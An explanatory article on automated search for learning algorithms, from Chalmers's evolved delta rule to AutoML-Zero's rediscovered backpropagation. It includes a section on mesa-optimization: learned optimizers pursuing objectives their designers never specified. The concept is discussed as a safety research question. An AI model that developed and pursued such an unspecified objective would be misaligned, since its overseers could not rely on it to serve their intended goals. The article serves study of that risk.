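# Automated search for learning algorithms, and whether it produces inner learners

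## Two nested loops and what counts as finding a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm is a procedure that uses data from a task to make a model better at that task. People design most learning algorithms in everyday use by hand. Automated search does part of this design work with a second, slower process that trains a model with each of many candidate algorithms, scores the results and keeps the candidates that score well. The field is also called meta-learning or learning to learn, and its experiments go back to at least 1990.

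Searches of this kind have rediscovered several known rules, including the delta rule, which changes each weight of a simple network in proportion to the error and the input; backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to the error; and momentum, which carries part of the previous change into the next one. Searches have also found new rules, such as Lion, a short program that updates a neural network's weights, and VeLO, an update rule that is itself a neural network. How impressive a result is depends heavily on how much of the answer the designers built in beforehand. The subject also matters for AI safety, because if a deliberate search can produce a learner, ordinary training might produce one without anyone intending it.

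### A line, a step size and a formula

Take the task of fitting a line through the origin, y = wx, to the two points (1, 2) and (2, 4). The model has a single adjustable number, the weight w, and its right value is 2. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model fits. Here it is the mean squared error over the two points, L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²], which simplifies to 2.5(w − 2)². The gradient g is the slope of the loss as w changes, in this case 5(w − 2). It is negative when w is too small and positive when w is too large, so a step against the gradient lowers the loss, provided the step is not too long. Gradient descent repeats such steps:

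w ← w − αg

The number α is the step size, or learning rate. If w starts at 0 and α = 0.1, the gradient is −10 and w moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving the remaining error each time. With α = 0.2, a single step takes w exactly to 2. With α = 0.5, each step overshoots and increases the error by half, so w diverges. A neural network has millions of weights or more, so g becomes a list with one entry per weight. In practice, g is computed from a small random batch of the data, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

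An inner loop is one complete run of a learning algorithm on one task, ending in a score. The outer loop is the slow process around it, and its simplest job is to choose the step size α. For example, it might try 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on the first task, running ten steps with each, and keep 0.2 because it gives the lowest final loss. On a second task, with the points (1, 3) and (3, 9), the gradient is 10(w − 3), and α = 0.2 makes w alternate between 0 and 6 forever. An outer loop that scores each value on both tasks picks 0.1, which solves the second task in one step and comes within 0.002 of the right weight on the first after ten steps.

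The outer loop can also choose the formula, from any short expressions built from w, g and the data. One candidate is w ← w − g / (2 · mean of x²). It reaches the best-fitting slope in one step on both tasks and on every other task of this form, which no fixed α can do. Another candidate is w ← 2, which ignores the data. Both formulas end with a loss of zero on the first task, so an outer loop that uses only that task cannot distinguish them. Only the longer formula is an inner learner, meaning something the outer loop produced that uses a task's own data to improve on that task. Adding the second task distinguishes them, because w ← 2 does not fit it.

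Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, write the aim of the outer loop as minimizing

L(φ) = E_f [ f(θ*(f, φ)) ]

where φ is everything the outer loop may change, f is the loss of one task, θ* is the set of weights that the inner loop reaches on that task, and E_f is the average over tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, build in a safeguard: the inner loop learns from one part of a task's data and the outer loop scores the result on another part. The score by which the outer loop ranks candidates is their fitness. Meta-training is the training of a learning algorithm in this way, over many inner-loop runs.

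How the outer loop moves from one candidate to the next depends on what it is searching through. For programs, the usual choice is some form of evolution. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, used regularized evolution, which copies and mutates the best of a random sample of the population and discards the oldest member, whatever its score. If φ is a list of numbers, the outer loop can run backpropagation through the steps of the inner loop, though long runs force researchers to cut the chain of steps short. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, note that this truncation biases the result. Evolution strategies avoid the chain altogether. They score many randomly perturbed copies of φ and estimate the gradient of the fitness F from the scores:

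∇E[F(φ + σε)] = (1/σ) · E[ε · F(φ + σε)]

Here ε is a random perturbation and σ its size. The update moves φ towards the perturbations that scored well, in proportion to their scores. All these methods need a training run for each score, so researchers usually score candidates on proxy tasks, which are small tasks that take little compute and stand in for the large task they care about.

### Momentum and Adam

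Two refinements of gradient descent come up again and again, both as things that searches find and as standards to beat. Momentum goes back to Polyak's heavy ball method, which *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) presents through the picture of a heavy ball rolling down into a valley. The method adds a fraction β of the previous step to the current one:

w_new = w − αg + β(w − w_old)

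With β = 0 this is gradient descent again. In a long, narrow valley, plain gradient descent zigzags between the walls. Momentum partly cancels the sideways steps, because they alternate in direction, and builds up speed along the valley floor. It can also overshoot, as in the line example with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, where w goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and then on to 2.5, although the gradient at 2 is zero.

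Programmers often write momentum with a running sum of gradients instead: m ← βm + g, then w ← w − αm. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that the two versions are equivalent. When α is constant, this is because the previous step was −α times the old m, so the term −αβm in the new step is β times the previous step.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

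m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ), where t counts the steps

w ← w − α · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Kingma and Ba suggest α = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸, where this ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The third line corrects a bias. Both averages start at zero, so after one step m is only a tenth of the gradient, and dividing by 1 − 0.9 restores it to full size. Dividing by √v̂ then removes the scale of the gradient. The two line-fitting tasks begin with gradients of −10 and −30, and on both Adam's first step moves w by 0.001. Kingma and Ba show that the step stays roughly within α in most circumstances, which makes α easier to set in advance. Adam is slow in this toy case, since at the default setting w needs about two thousand steps to get from 0 to 2. It has nevertheless worked well on real networks, and *Gradient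 Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still lists Adam among the most commonly used optimizers in deep learning.

### Where the outer loop keeps what it finds

An outer loop can express the learning algorithm it finds as a short, readable program, like the formulas above. People can inspect such a program, simplify it and copy it into other software. Real and colleagues suggest that a rule in symbols is also easier to transfer than a set of coefficients. However, searching for programs is difficult because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They calculated that a rule with around twenty inputs and a memory of twenty steps would need more than 380 variables in its formula, and they did not attempt to find one.

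The outer loop can instead adjust the weights of a second neural network that produces the updates. Andrychowicz and colleagues kept the form of gradient descent but replaced the term −αg with a network's output, so that w ← w + u(g, h; φ), where h is the network's memory of earlier gradients and φ its weights. Their network has two layers of 20 units and updates each weight of the trained model using the same φ but a separate memory, so a very small network can train a much larger one. An update rule stored this way is called a learned optimizer. During an inner loop, φ stays fixed and only the trained model's weights and the memory change. Goldie and colleagues call such algorithms almost completely uninterpretable, but they also found them the most scalable option, and practically the only one for rules with many inputs.

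A network can also learn while all its weights stay fixed. Activations are the temporary numbers that a network computes as it processes an input. In a recurrent network, which reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory along, or in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, activations can hold what the sequence has revealed so far. For example, a network meta-trained on many different lines might receive (1, 2), then (2, 4), then the number 3 alone, and output 6. If the pairs were (1, 3) and (3, 9), it would output 9 for the same question. This is called in-context learning. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent network this way for reinforcement learning. A slow, general-purpose algorithm set the weights, which encode the fast learning procedure, and the activations store the state of that procedure on the current task. No line of code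 or separate network in this design specifies an update rule, so researchers have to find out after training whether the network follows one, and which.

### Three questions for every case

The claim that a search "found" a learning algorithm can describe very different achievements. They differ in what the designers supplied, whether the result was already known (and how the researchers checked that it matched), and whether the algorithm works on tasks unlike those used in the search.

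Designers always build some structure into the search. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their optimizer network the gradient and had it return a step, so the search only had to find a good mapping from gradients to steps. Real and colleagues supplied far less, excluding derivatives and machine-learning concepts from the building blocks. But their set-up still runs a function named Learn after each training example, and only Learn has access to the correct answer. The search therefore just has to fill in a learning step that is already there. The starting point also matters. When Goldie and colleagues had a language model propose new optimizers, starting from Adam, the best proposal was very similar to Adam.

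A claim of rediscovery rests on a comparison with a known algorithm, which can be weak or strong. For programs, the obvious method is to read the formula, but the two ways of writing momentum show that different text can hide the same rule. The winning formula in the line example is Newton's method, which is centuries old, because 2 · mean of x² is the curvature of the loss, its second derivative. Real and colleagues also removed pieces of the evolved code to see whether performance dropped, and inserted them into simpler algorithms to see whether it rose. Networks that learn in their activations have no code to read, and a match may hold only for certain data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that, under one condition on the data, a trained transformer carries out a single step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem, but that in general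 it does not perform plain gradient descent. Real and colleagues acknowledge that in their own first experiments, training data labelled by a neural network and a hand-picked set of operations biased the search towards the known answer.

A learning algorithm generalizes if it trains models well on new tasks, whereas an ordinary model generalizes if it does well on new examples from its task. The new tasks can be close to the old ones or far from them. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained their optimizer network on a small image classifier with one layer of 20 units. It still beat the hand-designed optimizers when they doubled the layer's width, and again when they added a second layer. It failed when they replaced the sigmoid activation function, the simple non-linear operation inside each unit, with a ReLU, a small change that a person using Adam would rarely worry about.

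The worst pattern is meta-overfitting, in which fitness on the proxy tasks keeps rising while performance on larger unseen tasks falls. The outer loop that settled on α = 0.2 after seeing one line overfit mildly in the same way. An algorithm that does better on the search tasks can therefore do worse elsewhere, and the reverse can also happen. In one of Goldie and colleagues' comparisons, the algorithms that a language model proposed did significantly worse than the rest on the training environments but best on unfamiliar ones. It also matters whether anyone retuned the algorithm for the new task. Those language-model algorithms had constants tuned separately for each environment, which is an easier test than running a rule unchanged.

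### Having an update rule and having an objective

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms used to discuss the safety question in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A base optimizer is an optimizer that searches through algorithms; in ordinary machine learning it is gradient descent. If the algorithm it finds is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective, which the programmers did not specify. They distinguish mesa-optimization from meta-optimization, in which the designers set optimization as the task, as in a deliberate search for better optimizers.

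An update rule is a formula that turns data or gradients into changes of weights or internal state. Having one is a weaker property than having an objective of one's own. The Newton formula from the line example is an update rule and even minimizes a loss, but the designers wrote the loss. A system that keeps an average payoff for each of several slot machines, and revises it after every pull, also has an update rule. It is doubtful whether revising an average counts as search, and a commenter under *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, would not normally call it "search".

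The term "mesa-optimization" is not used uniformly, however. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) applies it to a transformer that takes gradient steps on an in-context loss to fit an internal model to the sequence it is reading. That loss is an objective in the technical sense, but a very narrow one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists as an open question which other objectives transformers could optimize in this way.

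The two properties also require different evidence. To establish that a system learns, experimenters can give it more data from a task and measure whether it improves. Behaviour alone does not establish that a system has an objective, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search.

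## Chalmers's evolved delta rule and the first searches, 1990 to 1994

An automated search had found the delta rule by 1990. In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) used a genetic algorithm, a search modelled on natural selection, to look for a procedure that trains small neural networks. Other researchers had used genetic algorithms to choose a network's weights or wiring, and some had studied how evolution and learning help each other, but they usually took backpropagation as given. Chalmers evolved the learning procedure itself, starting from candidates that could not learn.

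### A learning rule in 35 bits

Chalmers's networks connect their inputs directly to a single output unit. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum s through the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives a value between 0 and 1. One extra input is always 1, so its weight acts as an adjustable threshold.

Chalmers decided that the change in a weight could depend only on four numbers available at that connection: the input x, the unit's output o, the target t (the correct answer, which a teacher supplies) and the current weight w. Every connection uses the same formula, which combines these four signals and their six pairwise products:

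Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂x + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wx + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈xo + k₉xt + k₁₀ot)

The search only has to choose the numbers k₀ to k₁₀. Each of k₁ to k₁₀ takes three bits, one for the sign and two for a magnitude of 0, 1, 2 or 4. The overall scale k₀ takes five bits, and its magnitude is either 0 or a power of two between 1/256 and 64. That makes 35 bits. For example, the string

11011 000 000 000 000 000 000 000 010 110 000

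sets k₀ = 4, k₈ = −2, k₉ = 2 and everything else to zero, which gives Δw = 4(−2xo + 2xt) = 8x(t − o).

Chalmers scored each string by using its formula to train networks on 20 small classification tasks, such as reporting whether the fifth input is on or recognizing a single pattern of inputs. All the tasks are linearly separable, meaning that comparing some weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold always gives the right answer, so a network of this kind can solve them. Each network started with random weights between −1 and 1 and went through its examples ten times. The fitness was 100 × (1 − average error), averaged over the tasks, so 50 was chance and 100 was perfect. Chalmers measured the error on the same examples that the network had trained on, so a formula could score well by fitting those examples quickly, even if its networks answered incorrectly for patterns they had never seen.

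The genetic algorithm began with 40 random strings. In each generation it copied strings with probability proportional to their fitness, paired up 80% of the population to swap random segments, and flipped each bit with 1% probability. The best string always survived into the next generation. A run lasted 1,000 generations.

### What ten runs produced

In these symbols, the delta rule, also called the Widrow-Hoff rule, multiplies the input by the error t − o and a step size α:

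Δw = αx(t − o)

Suppose a network has two inputs with weights 0.5 and −0.3, and a threshold weight of −0.5. The example has the first input on and the second off, and the target is 1. The sum is 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0, the output is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. With α = 4, the first weight rises by 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2, to 2.5, and the threshold weight rises by the same amount, to 1.5. The second weight does not change, because its input was off and did not contribute to the error. The same example now gives a sum of 4 and an output of 0.98.

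At the start of a run, every string scored between 40 and 60. After 1,000 generations the best strings of ten runs scored 92.3 on average. Simplifying the coefficients that Chalmers lists gives these rules:

| Evolved rule for Δw | Number of runs | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 8(x − 0.5)(t − o) | 1 | 98.3 |
| 4x(t − o) | 1 | 98.0 |
| 4(x − 0.25)(t − o) | 1 | 97.6 |
| 0.25(4t − x − 2o − 2xo + 4xt − 2ot) | 3 | 92.9, 93.2 and 94.3 |
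| (x + 0.25w + 0.25)(t − o) | 1 | 89.8 |
| x(t − o) | 1 | 89.6 |
| Two longer formulas that include w | 2 | 89.8 and 79.2 |

The delta rule appears twice, with step sizes of 4 and 1. The smaller step scores more than eight points lower only because it makes less progress in ten passes. Chalmers counts the rules with x − 0.5 and x − 0.25 as slight variations of the delta rule. In the example above, the rule with x − 0.5 changes the first weight and the threshold weight by the same amounts as the delta rule, but it also lowers the weight of the inactive input by 2.

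The evolved formula and the textbook formula are identical after a line of algebra, so the claim of rediscovery is about as strong as it can be. Chalmers estimated that the delta rule emerged in perhaps 20% of all runs with similar settings. Of the 34 billion possible strings, 23,040 encode the delta rule with some positive step size, or about one in 1.5 million. A run scores at most 40,000 strings, and that many random strings would include a delta rule less than 3% of the time. Selection therefore helped a good deal, although most runs ended on other rules. Three of the ten runs ended on the same six-term formula, which keeps adjusting the weights of active inputs even when the answer is already right. A population can evidently get stuck on a decent rule that no small change would improve.

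### One task or twenty

Each run used 20 tasks from a pool of 30, which left ten for testing. On these unseen tasks, the ten evolved rules averaged 91.9, almost the same as their 92.3 on the tasks used in the search.

Chalmers then varied the number of tasks in the search from 1 to 20, with ten runs for each number. Fitness on the search tasks stayed at around 90 throughout, but performance on ten unseen tasks varied. Rules that had evolved on a single task scored 89.7 on that task and 53 on the unseen tasks, which is barely above chance. With up to nine search tasks, the unseen-task score was above chance but well below the score on the search tasks, and at about ten tasks the gap nearly closed. AutoML-Zero included a similar test thirty years later, and more recent studies have examined the effect of task diversity in other settings.

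A rule for changing weights can be specific to one task even though it contains no stored answers and starts from random weights. For example, the formula Δw = −x, which ignores the target, pushes every weight down until the output is always close to 0. The correct answer in Chalmers's pattern-recognition task is 0 for eleven of the twelve examples, so this formula would score about 92 there. On another of his tasks, where the answer is 1 for eight of the twelve, it would score 33. Like w ← 2 in the line-fitting example, the formula has the answer built in and hardly depends on the data. Chalmers compares single-task rules of this sort to an innate ability that unfolds as the individual develops, and he hesitates to call the process learning.

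Chalmers concluded that a sufficiently diverse environment produces general learning mechanisms. The experiment supports this only for a narrow meaning of "general", because the unseen tasks came from the same pool as the tasks used in evolution, all of them small and linearly separable with one output. That ten tasks were enough also depends on the formula, which has very little room for memorizing. A more flexible rule could presumably fit the peculiarities of ten tasks, and might need many more before learning became the easiest way to score well. He was cautious about extending the result to animals, whose genes also shape the initial structure of the brain.

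### What the formula ruled out

Chalmers's set-up contained much of the answer before the search began. He chose single-layer networks partly because a good learning rule for them was already known, and he admitted that it was not "entirely coincidental" that his formula could express that rule. The set-up also ran the formula after every example and gave it the target, so this is a clear case of a supplied learning step.

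The formula uses no information from earlier steps, so it cannot express momentum. It multiplies at most two signals together, which excludes even gradient descent on the squared error. With a sigmoid output, that method requires Δw = αx(t − o)o(1 − o), where o(1 − o) is the slope of the sigmoid. (The delta rule without this factor is exact gradient descent on a different loss, the cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong answers more heavily.) The formula also uses no information from elsewhere in the network, which excludes backpropagation, where the weight changes in early layers depend on errors in later ones.

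Chalmers saw this last limit as a general problem. To evolve backpropagation, he wrote, one would need either a very complex coding or a simple one "rigged in advance" to allow it. He also conceded that the experiment had given little insight into learning itself. He suggested searching for rules in areas that people understood less well, such as reinforcement learning, or replacing the fixed formula with expressions of any length, evolved using the genetic programming that John Koza had just described.

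### From fitting a rule to growing one

Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier were pursuing a similar idea in Montréal, and the first technical report on it also dates from 1990. In *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (1991), they write the change in a connection's strength as a function with adjustable parameters, Δw = F(local signals; θ), and search for values of θ that make networks learn well. As in Chalmers's experiment, many neurons share the same function. The Montréal group wanted a rule that a real synapse might follow, so they used only signals that would be available there.

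The learning rules of Bengio and colleagues have real-valued parameters instead of bits, so the outer loop can use gradient descent. The researchers also tried genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts harmful ones less often as the search goes on. Their problems were more varied than Chalmers's. Those in *On the Optimization of a Synaptic Learning Rule* (Bengio, Bengio and colleagues, 1997) include a model of conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia* and Boolean functions, some of which are not linearly separable, so no single-layer network can compute them.

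In *On the search for new learning rules for ANNs*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1995) also analyse how well a rule estimated on one set of tasks generalizes to others. They cite Vladimir Vapnik's statistical theory, which relates the gap between training and test error to the number of examples and the flexibility of the model. If tasks take the place of examples, the gap should shrink with more tasks and grow with more free parameters. Chalmers's curve has the shape this reasoning predicts.

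Whatever the optimizer, tuning θ only sets the constants in a formula whose form a person has chosen. In *Use of genetic programming for the search of a new learning rule*, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier (1994) searched over the form as well. Genetic programming stores a formula as a tree. In x(t − o), for example, the multiplication is at the top, with x on one branch and the subtraction on the other. The search swaps branches between good formulas, so their length, form and constants can all change. On classification tasks, it found better rules than the group's earlier methods had, and the best rule outperformed backpropagation on a given set of tasks.

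According to William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming, the winning rule resembles backpropagation with "the differential" cubed. If that means the slope of the sigmoid, o(1 − o), the rule mostly adjusts units with outputs near 0.5 and barely adjusts those near 0 or 1. The slope is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.9, a ratio of about 3 to 1, and cubing raises the ratio to about 21 to 1.

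The search could vary the form of the rule, but its ingredients were fixed. Radi and Poli list them in *Evolutionary Discovery of Learning Rules for Feedforward Neural Networks*: the signal entering the connection, the error at the receiving unit, the slope of that unit's activation function, and algebraic operations. They call this a very strong bias, because the search had only the ingredients needed to rediscover backpropagation, which multiplies the first three. The most difficult part of backpropagation is working out an error for units in the middle of a network, which have no target of their own, and the search was given that error. Radi and Poli add that the group tested the rule only on a very specific problem. The scale was also small. A benchmark that they take from the 1994 work has seven inputs, for the segments of a digital display, and four outputs that encode the digit.

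A few years later, Radi and Poli ran their own, less restricted search. They evolved separate formulas for the output layer and the hidden layer, and used units that jump from 0 to 1. Backpropagation fails on such units because their slope is zero almost everywhere. Radi and Poli still supplied the hidden layer with an error signal passed back from the layer above. All three output-layer rules they report contain the delta rule's product of input and error.

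The search measured fitness on a single tiny task, XOR, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. All three rules learned it in 20 out of 20 attempts, and they did equally well when Radi and Poli extended the task to three inputs, where the goal is to detect whether an odd number of them are on. With four inputs, the best rule succeeded every time, another succeeded in 5 attempts out of 20, and the third never did. The best rule and the one that succeeded 5 times had learned XOR equally reliably, so the fitness score could not distinguish them.

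## AutoML-Zero: evolving whole learning programs from basic arithmetic

The early searches looked only for the formula that changes the weights of a human-designed network. AutoML-Zero, by Real and colleagues at Google, searches for a whole program that defines the model, its starting weights, how it makes predictions and how it learns. Most of its searches start from empty programs, and the building blocks are operations such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector.

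### Programs with three functions

An AutoML-Zero program works on a small memory with numbered slots for single numbers (s0, s1 and so on), vectors (v0, v1) and matrices (m0, m1). Each instruction applies one operation to the contents of some slots and writes the result to a slot, as in s2 = s1 * s3.

The researchers chose 65 operations, including one that does nothing, by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The operations cover arithmetic, trigonometry, exponentials, vector and matrix products, maxima, averages and random numbers. None of them computes derivatives, so a program can follow a gradient only if it builds one from these operations.

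The instructions belong to three functions named Setup, Predict and Learn. A fixed evaluation loop runs them on a task as follows:

1. Set every memory slot to zero and run Setup once.
2. For each training example, put the input in v0 and run Predict. Whatever number Predict leaves in s1 counts as the prediction.
3. Put the correct answer in s0 and run Learn, then go on to the next example.
4. After the last training example, run only Predict on a set of validation examples and measure how good the predictions are.

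The memory persists throughout, so Setup can store weights, Learn can change them and Predict can use them. A program doesn't have to work this way. It can have an empty Learn function and still score well if Setup happens to store good weights. A program's fitness is its median score over D search tasks.

### Removing the oldest

The outer loop is regularized evolution, which *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced for designing image classifiers. AutoML-Zero picks a parent from a random sample of ten programs and replaces the oldest program in the population with a mutated copy of that parent.

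Discarding the worst candidate in the sample is more common, but a high scorer can then stay for the whole experiment, and the population tends to fill up with its near-copies. When the oldest member is discarded instead, every candidate disappears after a fixed number of cycles, so a design survives only as long as its copies keep winning. The 2018 paper argues that this explores more of the search space instead of focusing too early on whatever did well first.

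In AutoML-Zero, nine out of ten copies receive a mutation, which is one of three kinds with equal probability:

- It adds a random instruction to one of the functions or removes one. Removal is twice as likely, which keeps programs from growing needlessly.
- It replaces all the instructions in one function with random ones.
- It changes one argument of one instruction, such as the slot it reads from or the value of a constant.

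Most random changes to a program are harmful or do nothing, so the search depends on testing many programs quickly. The proxy tasks are so small that a single processor core can score between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second. The largest experiments used 10,000 processes for five days. If every process kept up the lower speed, they would have scored about nine trillion programs, compared with the 40,000 strings in one of Chalmers's runs.

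Four additions made the search more efficient. The first detects duplicates, which arise when a mutation leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, for example by adding an instruction whose result no other instruction reads. The search runs each new program on ten training and ten validation examples and condenses the 20 predictions into a fingerprint. If it has seen the fingerprint before, it reuses the old score, which makes the search about four times faster. The duplicate stays in the population because a later mutation could make its unused code useful. *Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (Gillard, Jonany and colleagues, 2023) includes two equivalent AutoML-Zero programs that fit a line with an offset, one of which contains extra instructions that have no effect.

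Each process also has its own population and regularly replaces half of it with programs drawn from all the processes, a step called migration. Half of the processes score programs on handwritten digits instead of photographs. Finally, "hurdles" stop the training of any program whose score falls below the top quarter of the population. Real and colleagues measured what each addition contributes, using 1,000 processes and 30 runs per version and allowing only the operations that a neural network needs.

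| Version of the search | Average accuracy of the best program | Runs that beat a plain neural network (75.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regularized evolution alone | 70.3% | 0% |
| With migration | 70.7% | 0% |
| With duplicate detection as well | 72.4% | 13% |
| With half the processes on digits as well | 72.9% | 27% |
| With hurdles as well | 73.8% | 53% |

With 100 processes, the full version beat the network in 10% of runs, and with 10 processes it never did. No run succeeded when all the processes used digits, so some variety in the search data helped.

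### How rare learning programs are

Architecture searches, such as the one for image classifiers, usually combine expert-designed layers, and good candidates are so common that random search often does nearly as well as more sophisticated methods. Real and colleagues tested whether this is also true of their programs. They began with linear regression, in which the correct answer is a weighted sum of eight inputs, with weights that differ between tasks. They counted a program as acceptable if its error was lower than that of a hand-written linear model trained by gradient descent.

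About one random program in 10 million was acceptable. Evolution found acceptable programs five times as often per program scored, although the researchers counted at most one success per evolution run. This was the easiest case, and they simplified it further by allowing only the necessary operations and fixing the length of each function. The Learn function had four instructions because gradient descent on a linear model needs four: subtract the prediction from the answer, multiply the error by the step size, multiply the result by the input, and add that to the weights.

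Acceptable programs are much rarer on slightly harder tasks, such as regression with an added offset. The lowest rate the researchers measured was about one in 10¹² random programs. In a post about the work, Real and colleagues wrote that evolution outperformed random search by a factor of up to tens of thousands in such sparse spaces. On non-linear data, random search found no acceptable programs.

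### One teacher network or a hundred

For the non-linear case, the researchers wanted to be sure that a good program existed. They labelled random inputs with a "teacher", a small neural network with random weights that computes

y = u · ReLU(Mx)

Here x is a list of eight numbers, M is an 8-by-8 matrix of first-layer weights, and u is a list of eight second-layer weights. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A program can get the right answers by containing the same formula with the same M and u.

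When the search used a single teacher, the winning program had the teacher's prediction formula, with the teacher's weights written in as constants. When Real and colleagues used more tasks, for example 100, each with its own random M and u, no fixed set of weights could fit them all. The search again found the prediction formula, but now with a Learn function that computes the weights from the examples by a form of backpropagation.

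This is the same contrast as in Chalmers's experiment, where rules evolved on one task had the answer built in. But Chalmers could not have evolved a program that stores a trained network, because his networks always started from random weights. In AutoML-Zero, a program can store the answer or learn it, and the number of tasks determines which scores better.

The evidence for the contrast is weaker than Chalmers's curve. The paper reports the one-task result in a single sentence, gives no success rates for either case and does not say how many tasks are needed before learning appears. The backpropagation program also came from one experiment, in which a quarter of the processes scored programs on one task with 100 training examples, and others used 5, 22 or 100 tasks with up to 100,000 examples each. Programs could therefore start where scoring took little compute and migrate to processes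 where only programs that learned scored well. This may well have helped, but it makes the figure of 100 tasks hard to interpret.

### The rediscovered program, line by line

The published program has three instructions in Setup, which set the step size to 4.1 and fill the two layers with small random weights. The table below shows Predict and Learn on an example with rounder numbers and an input of only two values. The input is (2, 1), the correct answer is 2 and the step size s3 is 0.1. The first-layer weights m1 have the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the second-layer weights v4 are (0.5, 0.5).

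| Instruction | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Predict** | | |
| v6 = dot(m1, v0) | multiplies the input by the first-layer weights | (2, −1) |
| v7 = maximum(0, v6) | applies the ReLU | (2, 0) |
| s1 = dot(v7, v4) | adds up the result using the second-layer weights | 1 |
| **Learn** | | |
| v3 = heaviside(v6) | marks each hidden unit as on (1) or off (0) | (1, 0) |
| s1 = s0 − s1 | computes the error | 1 |
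| s2 = s1 * s3 | multiplies the error by the step size | 0.1 |
| v2 = s2 * v3 | assigns it to the units that were on | (0.1, 0) |
| v3 = v2 * v4 | sends it back through the second-layer weights | (0.05, 0) |
| m0 = outer(v3, v0) | multiplies it by each input | rows (0.1, 0.05) and (0, 0) |
| m1 = m1 + m0 | updates the first layer | rows (1.1, 0.05) and (0, −1) |
| v4 = v2 + v4 | updates the second layer | (0.6, 0.5) |

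If the same input comes again, the first hidden unit outputs 1.1 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 2.25 and the second stays off. The prediction rises from 1 to 2.25 × 0.6 = 1.35, closer to the correct answer of 2.

The line v3 = v2 * v4 is the core of backpropagation because it passes the error back to each hidden unit through the weight connecting that unit to the output. AutoML-Zero's search had to construct this signal, whereas Bengio's group and Radi and Poli supplied it to their searches.

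Comparing the program with the exact gradient shows a difference, however. Write e for the error and h for the hidden outputs. On the squared error ½e², gradient descent with step size α changes the two layers by

ΔM = αe (u ∘ on) xᵀ

Δu = αe h

where "on" is the list of ones and zeros from the first line of Learn and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The evolved first-layer change is the same as the exact one. The second-layer change is αe · on, so it uses whether a unit was on and ignores how strongly. In the example, the first hidden output is 2, and the exact change to its weight is 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2, twice the evolved change of 0.1. With the exact step the prediction would have gone to 2.25 × 0.7 = 1.575.

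The shortcut is still a sensible learning rule because both versions change each second-layer weight in the same direction, so a small enough step reduces the error on the current example. The published version takes eight instructions, while exact gradient descent takes nine with these operations, which is the length the designers had fixed for Learn. The shortcut may also suit the weights in Setup. The first-layer weights start at around 10⁻⁸, which makes the hidden outputs tiny, so the exact rule would hardly change the second layer at first, while the evolved rule makes full-size updates. Real and colleagues label the line as approximate in their comments but describe the program as backpropagation by gradient descent, which slightly overstates the match.

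The designers gave this run a lot of help. They allowed only the operations that appear in a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, three for Predict and eight for Learn, and fixed the number of instructions at three for Predict and nine for Learn. The evolved program uses each of the eleven operations exactly once, so the search had to find the right order and memory slots. This was still a hard problem, since by a rough count there are more than 10³⁷ ways to fill the two functions, although many are equivalent. No other group seems to have published a repeat of the experiment, so its success rate remains unknown.

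### Searching with the full vocabulary

The main experiments dropped the teacher networks and the hand-picked operations. Predict and Learn could now use 58 operations each and grow to 21 and 45 instructions, respectively. The tasks came from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and ships. The researchers used 36 of the 45 possible pairs for the search and kept the other nine for choosing among the results. To save compute, they reduced each image from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256 by multiplying it by a random matrix.

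In 13 of 20 experiments, the best program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on the nine unseen pairs. Real and colleagues then took the best program overall and tested it on full-size images. They first retuned its constants, and gave two hand-designed baselines the same total compute that they had spent on finding and tuning the evolved program. The tests on other datasets also used pairs of classes:

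| Dataset | Evolved program | Two-layer network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06% | 82.22% | 77.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 88.12% | 85.14% | 59.58% |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 80.78% | 78.44% | 76.44% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60% | 98.21% | 97.90% |

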